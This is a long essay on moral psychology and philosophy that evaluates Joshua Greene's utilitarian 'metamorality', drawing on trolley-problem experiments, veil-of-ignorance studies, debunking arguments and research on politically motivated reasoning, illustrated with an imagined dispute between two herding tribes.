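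Utilitarians can reply that every rule imposes losses on some people for the sake of others. Choosing R over Q leaves the northerners 1.5 units worse off and the southerners 0.5 better off, and the northerners don't enjoy that half unit either. So the fact that people are separate can't by itself determine which plan the tribes should choose. Rawls must also claim that some people's losses matter more, and Nagel describes him as setting priorities by urgency.

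The objection is stronger when many small gains outweigh one large loss. Suppose a council could build a road through a herder's farm. The herder would lose 100 units of welfare, and 10,000 people would each gain 0.02 units by avoiding a short detour. The gains add up to 200, so a utilitarian would build the road, although no traveller would gain nearly as much as the herder would lose. The council could instead compare people one at a time and help whoever has the most at stake. That would save the farm, but it would also mean saving one herder from a loss of 100 rather than a thousand herders from losses of 99 each, which few people would accept. Most people seem to want something in between, but it is hard to state a precise rule for it.

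Greene could explain away the herder's complaint as one more intuition, but Rawls also had a more practical worry, which is harder to dismiss if the aim is to find a standard people will follow. He thought people shouldn't agree to principles they might be unable to live with. Under P the southerners are only 1 unit better off than if they went back to fighting. A bad harvest or a few insults that cost them 2 units would make war look better. Under Q they could suffer the same loss and still have reason to keep the peace. A utilitarian could respond by counting the risk of war against P, but the tribes would then need to predict how much unfairness the southerners will tolerate.

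### What people choose behind a veil

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used versions of Harsanyi's and Rawls's imaginary choices in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In the footbridge case, some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people whose lives were at stake, and said what they would want the decision-maker to do. They then judged the ordinary version of the case. They were more willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save five than participants who had judged only the ordinary version. The exercise also produced more utilitarian answers in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real choice between a more effective and a less effective charity. The researchers tested whether anchoring, thinking about probabilities or simply taking other people's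 perspectives could explain the results, and concluded that they could not.

The same method affected people's views about who should get scarce ventilators in the pandemic. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (2021), asked people which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were young or old. In a study of 414 people and a replication with 1,276, this increased support for saving younger patients. Older participants who had done the exercise supported favouring the young, while other older participants opposed it. This helps Greene's case, because it suggests that a short exercise can reduce the influence of self-interest on what people think is right.

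Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that the findings support consequentialism, but the findings don't show that people should add welfare up. In the footbridge case somebody dies whatever happens, so the worst-off person fares equally badly, and a rule of helping the worst-off gives no reason to let five people die instead of one. Participants were choosing between saving more lives and respecting a rule against harming someone, not between plans like P, Q and R. The instructions also gave participants an equal chance of being each person affected, which is Harsanyi's assumption rather than Rawls's.

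In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) gave people a choice much closer to that one. Small groups discussed four principles for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. The members didn't know which income they would receive, and real payments depended on the principle they chose together. Groups were able to agree, and most chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Hardly any chose Rawls's principle of maximizing the lowest income. Polish researchers repeated the initial experiments and got similar results.

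With a minimum of 2 units, this principle would lead the tribes to choose Q. But the participants were dividing income, and an extra £5,000 does more for someone who earns £5,000 than for someone who earns £50,000. A person who wanted only the highest expected welfare might therefore insist on a minimum income. The results count against maximising average income, but they don't show whether the participants would have wanted a minimum if they had been dividing welfare instead.

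Later studies have given mixed results. In *Decisions behind the veil*, participants widely supported both utilitarianism and Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, but gave utilitarianism priority. Earlier experiments had found little support for applying Rawls's difference principle to income. Teng, Wang and Yang used stakes closer to those Rawls had in mind, with a heavy penalty for losing primary goods, and a clear majority of participants chose to protect the worst-off. In the five studies in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), 2,508 participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off member of a group or maximise the group's total. Those who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose helping the worst-off than those who did.

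*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) used dilemmas about self-driving cars to compare a veil modelled on Rawls with one modelled on Harsanyi's equal chances. Both could influence people's judgements, but the effect depended on the order in which participants received the information. A council that used such an exercise would first have to agree on the instructions, and each side might prefer the version that helped it.

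*Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, from the Swiss university UniDistance, summarises the experiment most relevant to Greene's tribes, by Michael Kurschilgen. He asked some participants to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance before they made choices that affected other people. They became less selfish but moved further apart, because some cared more about equality and others about efficiency. Showing them what their peers had chosen did not reduce this disagreement. A northerner and a southerner who took part might both stop arguing for their own tribe's advantage and find that one sincerely favoured P and the other R.

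## Whether intuitions against utilitarianism can be set aside

A southerner who still prefers plan R after imagining that he could be anybody has a moral intuition that conflicts with adding welfare up, not just a bias towards his own tribe. Greene can't talk him out of it by appealing to shared values. Everyone prefers more happiness if all else is equal, but the southerner thinks all else isn't equal, because R divides the gains more evenly. Greene therefore has to give people a reason to distrust the intuitions that stop them from maximising happiness. He looks for one in psychology, and much of his evidence comes from experiments about runaway trolleys.

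### The switch and the footbridge

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. In the switch case, a trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can hit a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Advanced Trolleyology and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2014), 87 per cent of people in the experiments Greene discusses approved of hitting the switch, and 31 per cent approved of pushing the man.

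One person dies and five live in both cases, so someone who only counted lives would treat them alike. Many philosophers explain the difference with the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. It forbids harming someone as a means to a good end but sometimes allows the same harm as a side effect. Pushing the man off the bridge uses him as a means because his body stops the trolley, while the death of the worker on the side track is a side effect because diverting the trolley would save the five even if that track were empty. If the doctrine is correct, utilitarianism gives the wrong answer about the footbridge.

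Greene argues that people think about the two cases in different ways. In his dual-process theory, the thought of shoving someone to his death triggers an automatic setting, a quick emotional reaction, while counting lives takes slower reasoning in manual mode. Hitting a switch triggers little emotion, so most people choose to save more lives. As Nagel explains, brain scans support this. Thinking about cases like the footbridge raises activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is associated with emotion, while cases like the switch raise activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is associated with calculation. Patients whose emotions were blunted by damage to the ventromedial region approved of pushing the man five times as often as other people did.

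Some of the other early evidence was weaker than it looked. In 2001 Greene's group reported that people took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of a harmful "personal" act and 5.0 seconds to reject one, as one would expect if approval required overriding an emotion. Selim Berker pointed out in 2009 that these averages included cases such as an architect who could push his unpleasant boss off a building, which almost everybody quickly condemns. Greene's group had by then acknowledged that the difference disappeared without such cases. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the scenarios from the 2001 study. Most of the five agreed that a scenario set a deontological option against a consequentialist one in only 5 of the 19 personal cases and 10 of the 22 impersonal ones.

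### What makes pushing worse

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) varied the footbridge case one step at a time to find out which feature of it bothers people. They stopped people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each one version of the story. In some versions the rescuer drops the man through a trapdoor instead of pushing him. The table shows the approval rates for these and related cases, as Philosophical Disquisitions reports them from *Moral Tribes*.

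| Case | What happens to the one person | Does the rescuer's muscle force move him? | Does the plan depend on harming him? | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley hits him on a side track | No | No | 87% |
| Loop | The same, but the side track rejoins the main one, so only his body stops the trolley | No | Yes | 81% |
| Remote footbridge | A distant switch opens a trapdoor under him | No | Yes | 63% |
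| Footbridge switch | A switch beside him opens the trapdoor | No | Yes | 59% |
| Footbridge pole | The rescuer knocks him off with a long pole | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Footbridge | The rescuer pushes him off by hand | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Obstacle | The rescuer runs to reach a switch and knocks him off a narrow bridge on the way | Yes | No | 81% |

People's judgments depended on "personal force", which Greene and colleagues define as force from the agent's own muscles acting directly on the victim. Pushing someone with a pole involves personal force, but using a trapdoor or a gun doesn't. Standing farther from the victim made no significant difference, and neither did using a pole instead of hands. They found the same pattern in a story about a speedboat that must lose a passenger to save five swimmers. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), 91 people gave average ratings of 2.28 for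 pushing him out by hand, 2.33 for using an oar and 3.3 for accelerating so that he falls off the back.

In a further experiment with 366 people, ratings fell only when the rescuer both used muscle force and meant to strike the victim as part of the plan. Participants who thought the plan would turn out worse in real life gave it lower ratings, but the effects remained after controlling for this.

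In *Moral Tribes*, Greene suggests that people have a simple mental alarm that checks their plans for violence. The alarm follows only the steps that lead from an action to its goal, so it responds to harm used as a means but misses harm that is a side effect. If he is right, the doctrine of double effect is a respectable-sounding description of this limitation. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, likewise says that people's sensitivity to the difference between means and side effects may reflect the limits of their cognitive architecture.

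In the table, replacing the push with a remote trapdoor raises approval by 32 points, more than half of the 56-point gap between the footbridge and the switch, leaving 24 points between the remote trapdoor and the switch. Greene admits that personal force and intention together don't explain why people accept the loop case more readily than the trapdoor. He also notes that people recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, although this involves no pushing. He thinks the most promising explanation is that people learn to feel bad about kinds of action that have usually ended badly, and still feel bad when they know a particular action won't. If so, the reactions are generally sensible but mistaken in unusual cases, which is a milder criticism than calling them a blind spot.

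### How the findings have held up

Most of the early participants were American, so the reactions could have been a local custom. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 responses to the switch, loop and footbridge cases. People ranked the three cases in the same order in every country, but a smaller share accepted the sacrifice in Eastern countries than in Western ones, as *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* notes. The share was also lower where people find it harder to form new relationships.

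In 2022 Bago and colleagues repeated Greene's experiments in 45 countries. In the part on personal force, which had 7,744 participants before exclusions, using muscle force lowered approval in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. They confirmed in the West that this effect depends on intention, but their evidence elsewhere was inconclusive. A smaller replication by Lynds and Mackinnon in 2024, which FORRT's *Pushing moral buttons* records as "mixed", also found that personal force lowered ratings. The claim that distance makes no difference is less secure. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* describes newer work by Federica Alfeo and colleagues suggesting that it does.

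People's overall willingness to sacrifice one person varies much more across populations than their ranking of cases. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people in the remote Yalimo valley of Papua were less inclined than Canadians to make utilitarian judgements, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of utilitarian answers among a farming population in Nicaragua.

Greene's claim that utilitarian answers come from slow reasoning has held up less well than his claim about force. In a 2008 experiment by his own group, a distracting mental task slowed people's utilitarian answers but didn't make them less common. In 2017 Michał Białek and Wim De Neys found that people who rejected a sacrifice were still drawn to saving more lives, even while a memory task occupied them. Bago and De Neys later asked people for an instant answer and then a considered one. Most of those who ended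 up with the utilitarian answer had given it straight away.

Other researchers doubt that the alarm is as rigid as Greene's theory implies. The usual trolley cases force people to choose one extreme or the other. Ricardo Guzmán, Leda Cosmides and colleagues instead gave people dilemmas with intermediate options, in which they could sacrifice a few people to save some but not all of the others. Many participants chose a compromise, and their choices were consistent with each other. They seemed to be weighing harm to the victims against lives saved.

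Zhu, Ruff and colleagues (2026) studied whether moral choices use the brain's general-purpose decision-making processes. They scanned people who alternated between moral and perceptual choices about the same images. One mathematical model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, fitted both kinds of choice. But the brain represented conflict between the options in different patterns for each kind, and in some areas, such as the temporoparietal junction, the signals for moral and perceptual conflict were opposite. They conclude that evolution shaped special neural processes for life in groups. This fits badly with the picture of manual mode as an all-purpose problem solver that treats moral questions like any others. It's only indirect evidence, though, because judging what one sees is not much like planning a journey or comparing policies.

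Greene's case for utilitarianism does not need every part of the dual-process theory. If saving more lives is a quick intuition as well as a conclusion of slow reasoning, more people may share it, which helps his search for common ground. But he can then no longer recommend utilitarian answers on the ground that they come from reasoning and their rivals from gut feeling.

### The debunking argument

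A debunking argument gives a reason to trust a belief less because of what caused it. The legal philosopher John Danaher says on Philosophical Disquisitions that Greene never sets out his argument against double effect explicitly, and reconstructs it in roughly these steps.

1. If people accept a principle only because of an intuition, and the intuition responds to morally irrelevant factors, they should not accept the principle.
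2. People accept the doctrine of double effect only because of an intuition.
3. That intuition responds to personal force, which is morally irrelevant.
4. So people should not accept the doctrine of double effect.

Greene supports the third step by imagining that a friend phones from the tracks to ask whether he should kill one person to save five. Greene thinks you would hardly reply that it depends on whether he would have to push the person or could use a switch. This is persuasive, and people needed experiments to learn how much the push affected their own judgement.

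Even if personal force is irrelevant, it follows only that people should judge the push and the trapdoor alike, not that they should push. They could approve of both, as Greene hopes, or condemn both, on the grounds that the trapdoor is just as bad but doesn't feel like it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who helped make the trolley problem famous, eventually moved in the second direction and decided that the bystander shouldn't even turn the trolley. Danaher points out that irrelevant factors also affect support for the utilitarian answer.

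Berker also thinks deontological judgements are unlikely to respond to anything as crude as closeness or pushing. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, although the agent kills by pushing. The case refutes Greene's original account of "personal" harm but not his 2009 account, because the bystander's death is a side effect, as in the obstacle case.

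Berker also argues that a deontologist can make the same kind of argument against utilitarian intuitions, saying that they ignore relevant facts such as the separateness of persons. Each side is then back to asserting which facts matter. He adds that the brain scans play no part in the argument, because people who knew that their intuitions responded to an irrelevant factor would have reason to distrust them whichever part of the brain was active. Berker is right about the scans, but Greene's argument still relies on psychology, because survey experiments showed how much pushing affects people's judgments.

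Kahane describes debunking arguments as inferring that a belief is unjustified because the process that caused it doesn't track the truth about such matters. He warns that these arguments extend to other beliefs. Evolution probably also shaped the belief that suffering is bad, and if that is enough to discredit a belief, utilitarians lose their starting point too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think impartial benevolence escapes this problem because evolution would not have favoured it. But they believe in moral truth, so they can say that the other intuitions fail to track it.

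In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on trolleys. He holds that understanding moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism. Part of his case is the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, which says that people facing unfamiliar moral problems should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on controlled reasoning. Automatic responses work well only when genes, culture or experience have prepared them for the problem, so it would take a miracle for them to handle a new one well. This is sensible advice about global poverty or climate change. Its implications for the pasture are less clear, since each tribe has generations of experience with its own way of grazing. According to Kraaijeveld and Sauer, Greene answers a similar point by arguing that when groups disagree, further experience may only train each group more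 deeply in its own view.

### Illusions and measurements

Greene compares the footbridge intuition to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after people have measured them, but people no longer believe that they are. In the same way, people may still feel that pushing the man is wrong but decline to believe it.

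Nagel replies that a utilitarian calculation differs from measuring a line. A ruler settles how long the line is because everyone already agrees that rulers measure length. Counting lives settles what to do about the trolley only for people who accept that the number of lives is what matters, and accepting that is a moral evaluation, like the feeling the calculation is supposed to correct.

Nagel also offers a defence of rights that doesn't depend on the feeling. A moral system can give each person an area of life in which others may not interfere, as large as is compatible with everyone else having the same. Any such system needs boundaries, and a boundary can look arbitrary up close, as the one between the footbridge and the switch does, but that doesn't show that there should be none. Someone who accepts this defence can reject step 2 of the debunking argument, because she has a reason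 for the principle besides her intuition about the man on the bridge. Greene could suspect that she invented the reason afterwards to justify the feeling, but a feeling can lead a person to a good reason.

### Unreliable at what?

The philosopher Erik Wielenberg raised a more basic problem in his 2014 review of *Moral Tribes*. Kraaijeveld and Sauer develop it into what they call the incoherence objection and consider it the only one of five objections that seriously threatens Greene.

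1. Greene's case for a metamorality based on shared values depends on there being no moral truth, or none that people can reach.
2. His case against anti-utilitarian intuitions depends on their being unreliable, because they respond to morally irrelevant factors and miss relevant ones.
3. An intuition is unreliable only if there is a truth that it fails to track.
4. So he can't use both cases at once.

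If there are no moral facts about the footbridge case, people's horror at pushing the man cannot be mistaken about them, just as a thermometer cannot give a wrong reading if there is no temperature to measure.

Kraaijeveld and Sauer argue, by analogy with science, that Greene can't avoid this problem by giving up the first claim. If tribes disagreed about the origin of the universe and could discover the facts, it would be strange to propose that they settle the matter by adopting whichever theory works best for everyone. Likewise, nobody would need Greene's common currency if we could discover the moral truth.

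The objection is strongest against Greene's outright denial of moral truth in 2002. His later agnosticism is easier to defend, because an intuition can be wrong about a moral truth that nobody knows. But Greene could not then check intuitions against that truth to find out which are wrong. People can sometimes tell that a clock is faulty without knowing the time, for example if its reading changes whenever someone carries it into the next room. But they must already know that changing rooms doesn't change the time. Greene would similarly have to know that pushing doesn't change the morality of killing, and he needs to explain how he knows this.

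### Three ways out

Greene could assert that utilitarianism is true. Anti-utilitarian intuitions could then be mistaken about a moral truth, and the redundancy objection would also fail. Kraaijeveld and Sauer doubt that he would welcome this, since it would expose him to every rival claim to moral truth. They also doubt that it would win over any tribe. The northerners' Great Elder already claims to know the truth about what people deserve, and a utilitarian with a competing claim would add another tribe to the dispute.

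Greene could also call the intuitions undesirable rather than unreliable, because people who follow them produce less happiness. That doesn't require moral truth, but it is circular. He wants to discredit the intuitions to support maximising happiness, and he would discredit them by assuming that people should maximise it. A southerner who prefers R knows that it produces 9 units instead of 11, and has already denied that only the total matters.

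The argument would no longer be circular if Greene judged intuitions by a goal the tribes already shared, such as keeping the peace. But this test wouldn't always favour utilitarianism. The feeling that outsiders' suffering doesn't count would do badly on it, but a horror of attacking people with one's own hands would probably do very well.

The most promising reply draws on Greene's own wording. He calls intuitions oversensitive when they respond to things that "upon reflection, don't seem to be morally relevant" (p. 212). His examples are studies in which a defendant's race influenced juries. A juror who believes that race should make no difference, and learns that it affected her verdict, has reason to distrust that verdict. She doesn't need a theory of moral truth, because the verdict fails by her own standard. Kraaijeveld and Sauer take "relevant" to mean relevant to the truth, but Greene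 can take it to mean relevant according to the people who have the intuitions.

This reading also fits what Greene says about his method. Rawls recommended that people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, which he called reflective equilibrium. Greene wants them to also take into account what science has taught them about where their judgements come from. He claims only to show people conflicts among values they already hold, not to derive values from facts about the brain.

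Debunking an intuition works when both parties to a dispute agree that the factor behind it is irrelevant. Suppose a northerner is angrier at a southerner who drags ten sheep out of his field than at one who opens the gate and lets them wander off. If he agrees on reflection that he loses the same ten sheep either way, he has his own reason to ignore the extra anger. But he will still be angry about losing the sheep, because he thinks it matters that he raised them, and reflection is likely to make him surer of this. The southerner thinks it doesn't matter who raised them. Each can try to debunk the other's intuition, but neither has to accept the other's argument.

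Reflection doesn't reliably lead to utilitarian answers, even about trolley cases. In a 2020 survey of philosophers published on PhilPeople, 56 per cent of 1,740 respondents leaned towards not pushing the man and 22 per cent towards pushing him. Many of those against pushing would presumably agree that muscle force is irrelevant in itself, but say that using a person as a means is relevant. Greene may think they are rationalising a gut reaction, but if he overrules them, he is no longer judging intuitions by what the people who have them find irrelevant on reflection.

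The trolley experiments also concern an aversion to pushing someone to their death, which hardly enters into the herders' quarrel over how to divide a pasture. The intuitions that keep the tribes apart are about desert, equality, loyalty and what is sacred. Greene offers debunking explanations for some related intuitions, such as that we have a stronger duty to our own group, or to a person drowning nearby, than to many strangers far away. Some people will accept on reflection that distance is irrelevant, but fewer will accept that it is irrelevant whether the person drowning is their daughter.

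### When a shared feeling counts against the theory

Simon Rosenqvist, who also raised the redundancy objection, asks what a metamorality has to do to succeed. He finds three criteria in *Moral Tribes* and thinks Greene never makes clear which he means, or whether he means some combination.

| Criterion | What it requires | Effect of a universal aversion to violence |
|---|---|---|
| Settling disputes | Groups with different moralities can adopt the standard and use it to decide between them | Counts against utilitarianism |
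| Satisfaction | People are generally satisfied with the standard | Counts against utilitarianism |
| Fit with corrected intuitions | The standard organises the intuitions that remain after people discard biased ones | Helps utilitarianism, if the aversion is a bias |

Debunking helps only with the last criterion. Whether or not people's horror of violence is a bias, they will be reluctant to adopt a standard that recommends violence, and unhappy with it if they do. The evidence for Greene's psychology makes this problem worse, because if muscle force lowers approval of an act in every part of the world, the aversion is closer to a value all the tribes share than most of the values he considers are.

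The aversion may also have deep roots. *Moral Learning* (Nichols 2026) describes a 1964 experiment in which monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most of them went hungry rather than pull it. Newborn babies cry more at a recording of another newborn's crying than at a synthetic cry or white noise of the same loudness. These reactions to another creature's distress could also be an early form of the concern for others that utilitarians rely on. It would then be hard to discredit either the aversion or the concern by its origins without discrediting the other.

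Greene has a good reply for ordinary life. People who are willing to throw others off bridges are dangerous, and a society that allowed it would be frightened, so a utilitarian has reason to encourage the aversion to such acts and almost never to override it. He also concedes, as Philosophical Disquisitions notes, that we can learn something about a person's character from his use of personal force. But Greene thinks the aversion also affects people's views about torture, capital punishment and war (p. 253), and that it may lead them to reject violence that serves the greater good. A metamorality would most need support from all sides on these subjects.

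Earlier, the happiness standard looked likely to win a vote against any single tribe's rule, because it might be everybody's second choice. Rosenqvist's point suggests a stronger competitor, the rule that the tribes should produce as much happiness as they can without deliberately attacking anyone to get it. If the herders are like the people in Greene's experiments, about two thirds of whom would not push the man, they would probably vote for this rule instead.

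## Whether arguing about consequences settles disputes

Even if the tribes agree to produce as much happiness as they can without deliberately attacking anyone, they still have to find out which grazing system does that. Greene thinks this would be progress (pp. 301-305), because people can gather evidence about what makes life go well but, in his view, not about which rights exist. Anyone with a strong feeling can therefore "always posit the existence of a right" to match it (p. 302). Iran can talk about its nuclear rights, he says, and Israel about its right to self-defence. A shared standard would turn such a clash into a question of fact that both sides could investigate.

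### What it takes for evidence to move both sides

A southerner is 90 per cent sure that common herds make life better than private plots, while a northerner is only 10 per cent sure. They agree to try common herds on part of the pasture and count the hungry families each winter. They also agree that a good winter has a 60 per cent chance if common herds are the better system and a 30 per cent chance if they aren't. Each good winter should then double both people's odds that common herds are better. The northerner's odds start at 1 to 9, so after four good winters in a row they are 16 to 9, a probability of 64 per cent.

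A second northerner is more suspicious. He thinks that half the time, the southerners who do the counting announce a good winter whatever has happened. He puts the chance of that announcement at 80 per cent if common herds are better and 65 per cent if they aren't, so hearing it raises his odds that they are better by less than a quarter.

| Good winters announced in a row | Southerner | Northerner who trusts the count | Northerner who doesn't |
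|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 99% | 64% | 20% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 93% | 32% |

After seven winters, the southerner and the trusting northerner nearly agree although they started far apart, which is the kind of change Greene has in mind. No number of winters would have the same effect on a northerner who simply gives extra points to any plan that lets people keep what they earn, because those points aren't a prediction. But the evidence brings the two sides together only if they agree beforehand on what each result would mean, and the less they trust whoever reports it, the more slowly it does so.

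### Both sides can claim the larger total

Kraaijeveld and Sauer discuss the happiness objection, which they credit to Rosenqvist. Tribes that agree to maximise happiness will still disagree about what produces it, and even about what it is. Greene's own example shows the problem. Iran's leaders could sincerely believe that developing nuclear power will produce the most happiness, and Israel's leaders could sincerely believe that stopping them will. Both would be using Greene's standard, but they would be no nearer to peace than when they were talking about rights. Rosenqvist expects this to happen often, because Greene reports that people interpret ambiguous facts to suit their interests (p. 90).

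Rosenqvist adds that rights have an advantage here. A rule against taking another herder's sheep applies whatever anyone believes about next winter, whereas a utilitarian who wants the sheep can justify taking them by changing his forecast. The tribes would first have to agree on a system of rights, but Rosenqvist doubts that this is harder than agreeing on the total consequences of everything they do.

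Forecasts are easier to bias when they include long-run effects. The philosopher David Lyons called utilitarianism morally opaque because an act's consequences continue indefinitely and nobody can know their total. Suppose common herds would add 2 units of welfare a year for thirty years, or 60 in all. The northerner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that sharing everything will make his grandchildren idle and ruin the valley, which would lose 700 units. That expected loss of 70 outweighs the gain of 60, so he can accept every winter's count and still oppose common herds on utilitarian grounds. Nobody will know for a generation whether 10 per cent was too high.

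Utilitarians usually answer that people can ignore effects nobody can foresee, because such effects give no reason to prefer either option. This is reasonable when someone is deciding whether to help a neighbour mend a fence, but less helpful in a quarrel between tribes, since each side has definite beliefs about what the other's way of life will lead to.

Kraaijeveld and Sauer defend Greene by arguing that his standard would bring what they call discourse gains. Tribes that adopted it would stop setting their values against each other's and argue instead about what makes people happy and how to distribute happiness. There might be as much conflict as before, but a tribe that has agreed to consider everyone's happiness should at least be open to a settlement that doesn't give it everything it wants. Kraaijeveld and Sauer admit that this may be too optimistic.

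Arguing about consequences seems to help when a party makes a claim that others can check. If an elder says that women are happier with covered earlobes, people can ask the women, but asking them wouldn't test a claim that God requires the covering. However, if happiness was never the elder's reason for supporting the rule, he will respond to an unfavorable survey with another prediction, perhaps about the women's granddaughters. The argument is then more polite but no more likely to end. Psychologists can test how often people behave this way.

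### Reading a table about guns

For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues asked 1,111 American adults to interpret the results of a made-up experiment. Some read about a new cream for skin rashes, and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The gun problem resembled one with figures given in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*.

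| Cities | Crime went up | Crime went down | Share where crime went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the gun law | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Without it | 107 | 21 | 16% |

Crime was more likely to fall in cities with the law. But a hasty reader will notice that crime rose in most of those cities, or that it rose in 223 cities with the law and only 107 without it, and conclude that the law made things worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that these shortcuts would mislead, and 59 per cent of participants answered incorrectly. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

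People who scored well on a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, liberal Democrats did better when the correct answer was that the ban had cut crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it was that the ban had raised crime. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics fit the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points.

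The researchers concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, doing the arithmetic only when the shortcut led to an answer they disliked. Numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate ones to find the correct answer when it was welcome, but only 3 points more likely when it was not. For liberals the figures were 32 and 11.

Greene's advice could backfire if people reason this way. He wants people to switch to slow, careful thinking when tribes disagree, but the careful thinkers in this experiment were the most divided.

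Later studies have mostly failed to find that numeracy makes the division worse. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, gave the same kind of table to 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel. One of Kahan's co-authors had confirmed that the panel addressed his team's earlier complaints about unrepresentative samples. The tables covered gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics, but more numerate people did better whether it suited them or not. On guns, politics made a difference of about 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points, which is indistinguishable from chance, among the more numerate half. This is roughly the reverse of what Kahan and colleagues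 found.

Studies elsewhere fit this picture fairly well. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, tested 746 people on immigration and did not find more polarisation among the numerate. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of their pandemic questions in a sample of 1,114. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people's politics biased them. But when participants had to consider rival interpretations of the data before answering, numerate people were more likely than others to choose the correct one even if it contradicted their beliefs. A council could copy this by having each tribe read the other's account of the winter figures before voting.

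Political bias in reading data seems to be real but modest, and careful reasoning probably reduces it. This helps Greene's case, but the conditions were easy. The experimenters supplied the data, nobody had reason to think they had faked it, and there was one correct answer. In a real dispute, the sides also choose which cities to count, and they must decide how much a fall in crime matters to welfare compared with the freedom to carry a gun.

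Kahan and colleagues also explain why a factual question can become as bitter as a moral one, and this explanation could be right even if they were wrong about numeracy. A voter's mistake about gun laws does her almost no harm, since her vote won't decide the policy, but she may lose her friends' trust if she disagrees with them about guns. So it is sensible for her to believe what her group believes, but harmful for everyone if all voters do the same, which Kahan and colleagues compare to a tragedy of the commons. Few facts become signs of loyalty in this way. Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. But a utilitarian standard would make more facts matter to the outcome of moral disputes, and so give each side a reason to treat them as signs of loyalty. If a ruling about common herds depended on the number of hungry families,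 the two sides might soon dispute that number as much as they dispute the herds.

### Explaining how a policy works

People might be less certain of their forecasts if they realised how little they understood the policies. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested this by asking Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a flat tax or a cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits would work. In the first experiment, the 198 participants' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Their positions also became slightly more moderate, moving on average from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (most extreme).

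The second experiment analysed data from 112 people. Some explained how a policy would bring about its effects, and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only those who explained became more moderate. In the third experiment, participants could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the issue. Among those who began with the strongest views, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had explained how the policy would work.

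These results would be very useful to Greene if they were reliable. A person listing reasons can fall back on a value or a rule, such as "people should keep what they earn", but explaining a mechanism makes her trace causes and effects, as Greene's standard requires. Doing so would apparently bring the two sides a little closer before anyone had collected any data.

The results do not appear to be reliable. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists two attempts to replicate the study and records both as failures. In 2021, Crawford and Ruscio repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. People again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but they didn't become significantly more moderate. In Walker and colleagues' 2023 attempt, making people aware of how little they understood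 did not make their positions less extreme either. It seems, then, that a northerner can discover that he has no idea how common herds work and be just as opposed to them. His opposition may have rested on trust in his elders rather than on a theory of how common herds work, and discovering his own ignorance would give him no reason to stop trusting them.

### Whom people trust to count welfare

The two northerners in the first table differed only in whether they trusted the people doing the counting, so it matters how people feel about those who decide by adding up welfare.

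Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, used trolley-style dilemmas to study how moral judgments affect trust, with more than 2,400 participants according to the Cornell Daily Sun (2016). After learning whether someone would kill one innocent person to save five, participants played a game in which they could give that person money and hope to get some of it back. They generally placed more trust in people who refused to kill than in people who agreed to. FORRT records a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. Everett and colleagues suggest that rejecting such sacrifices made our ancestors more attractive as partners, which might be why the intuition against them is so common.

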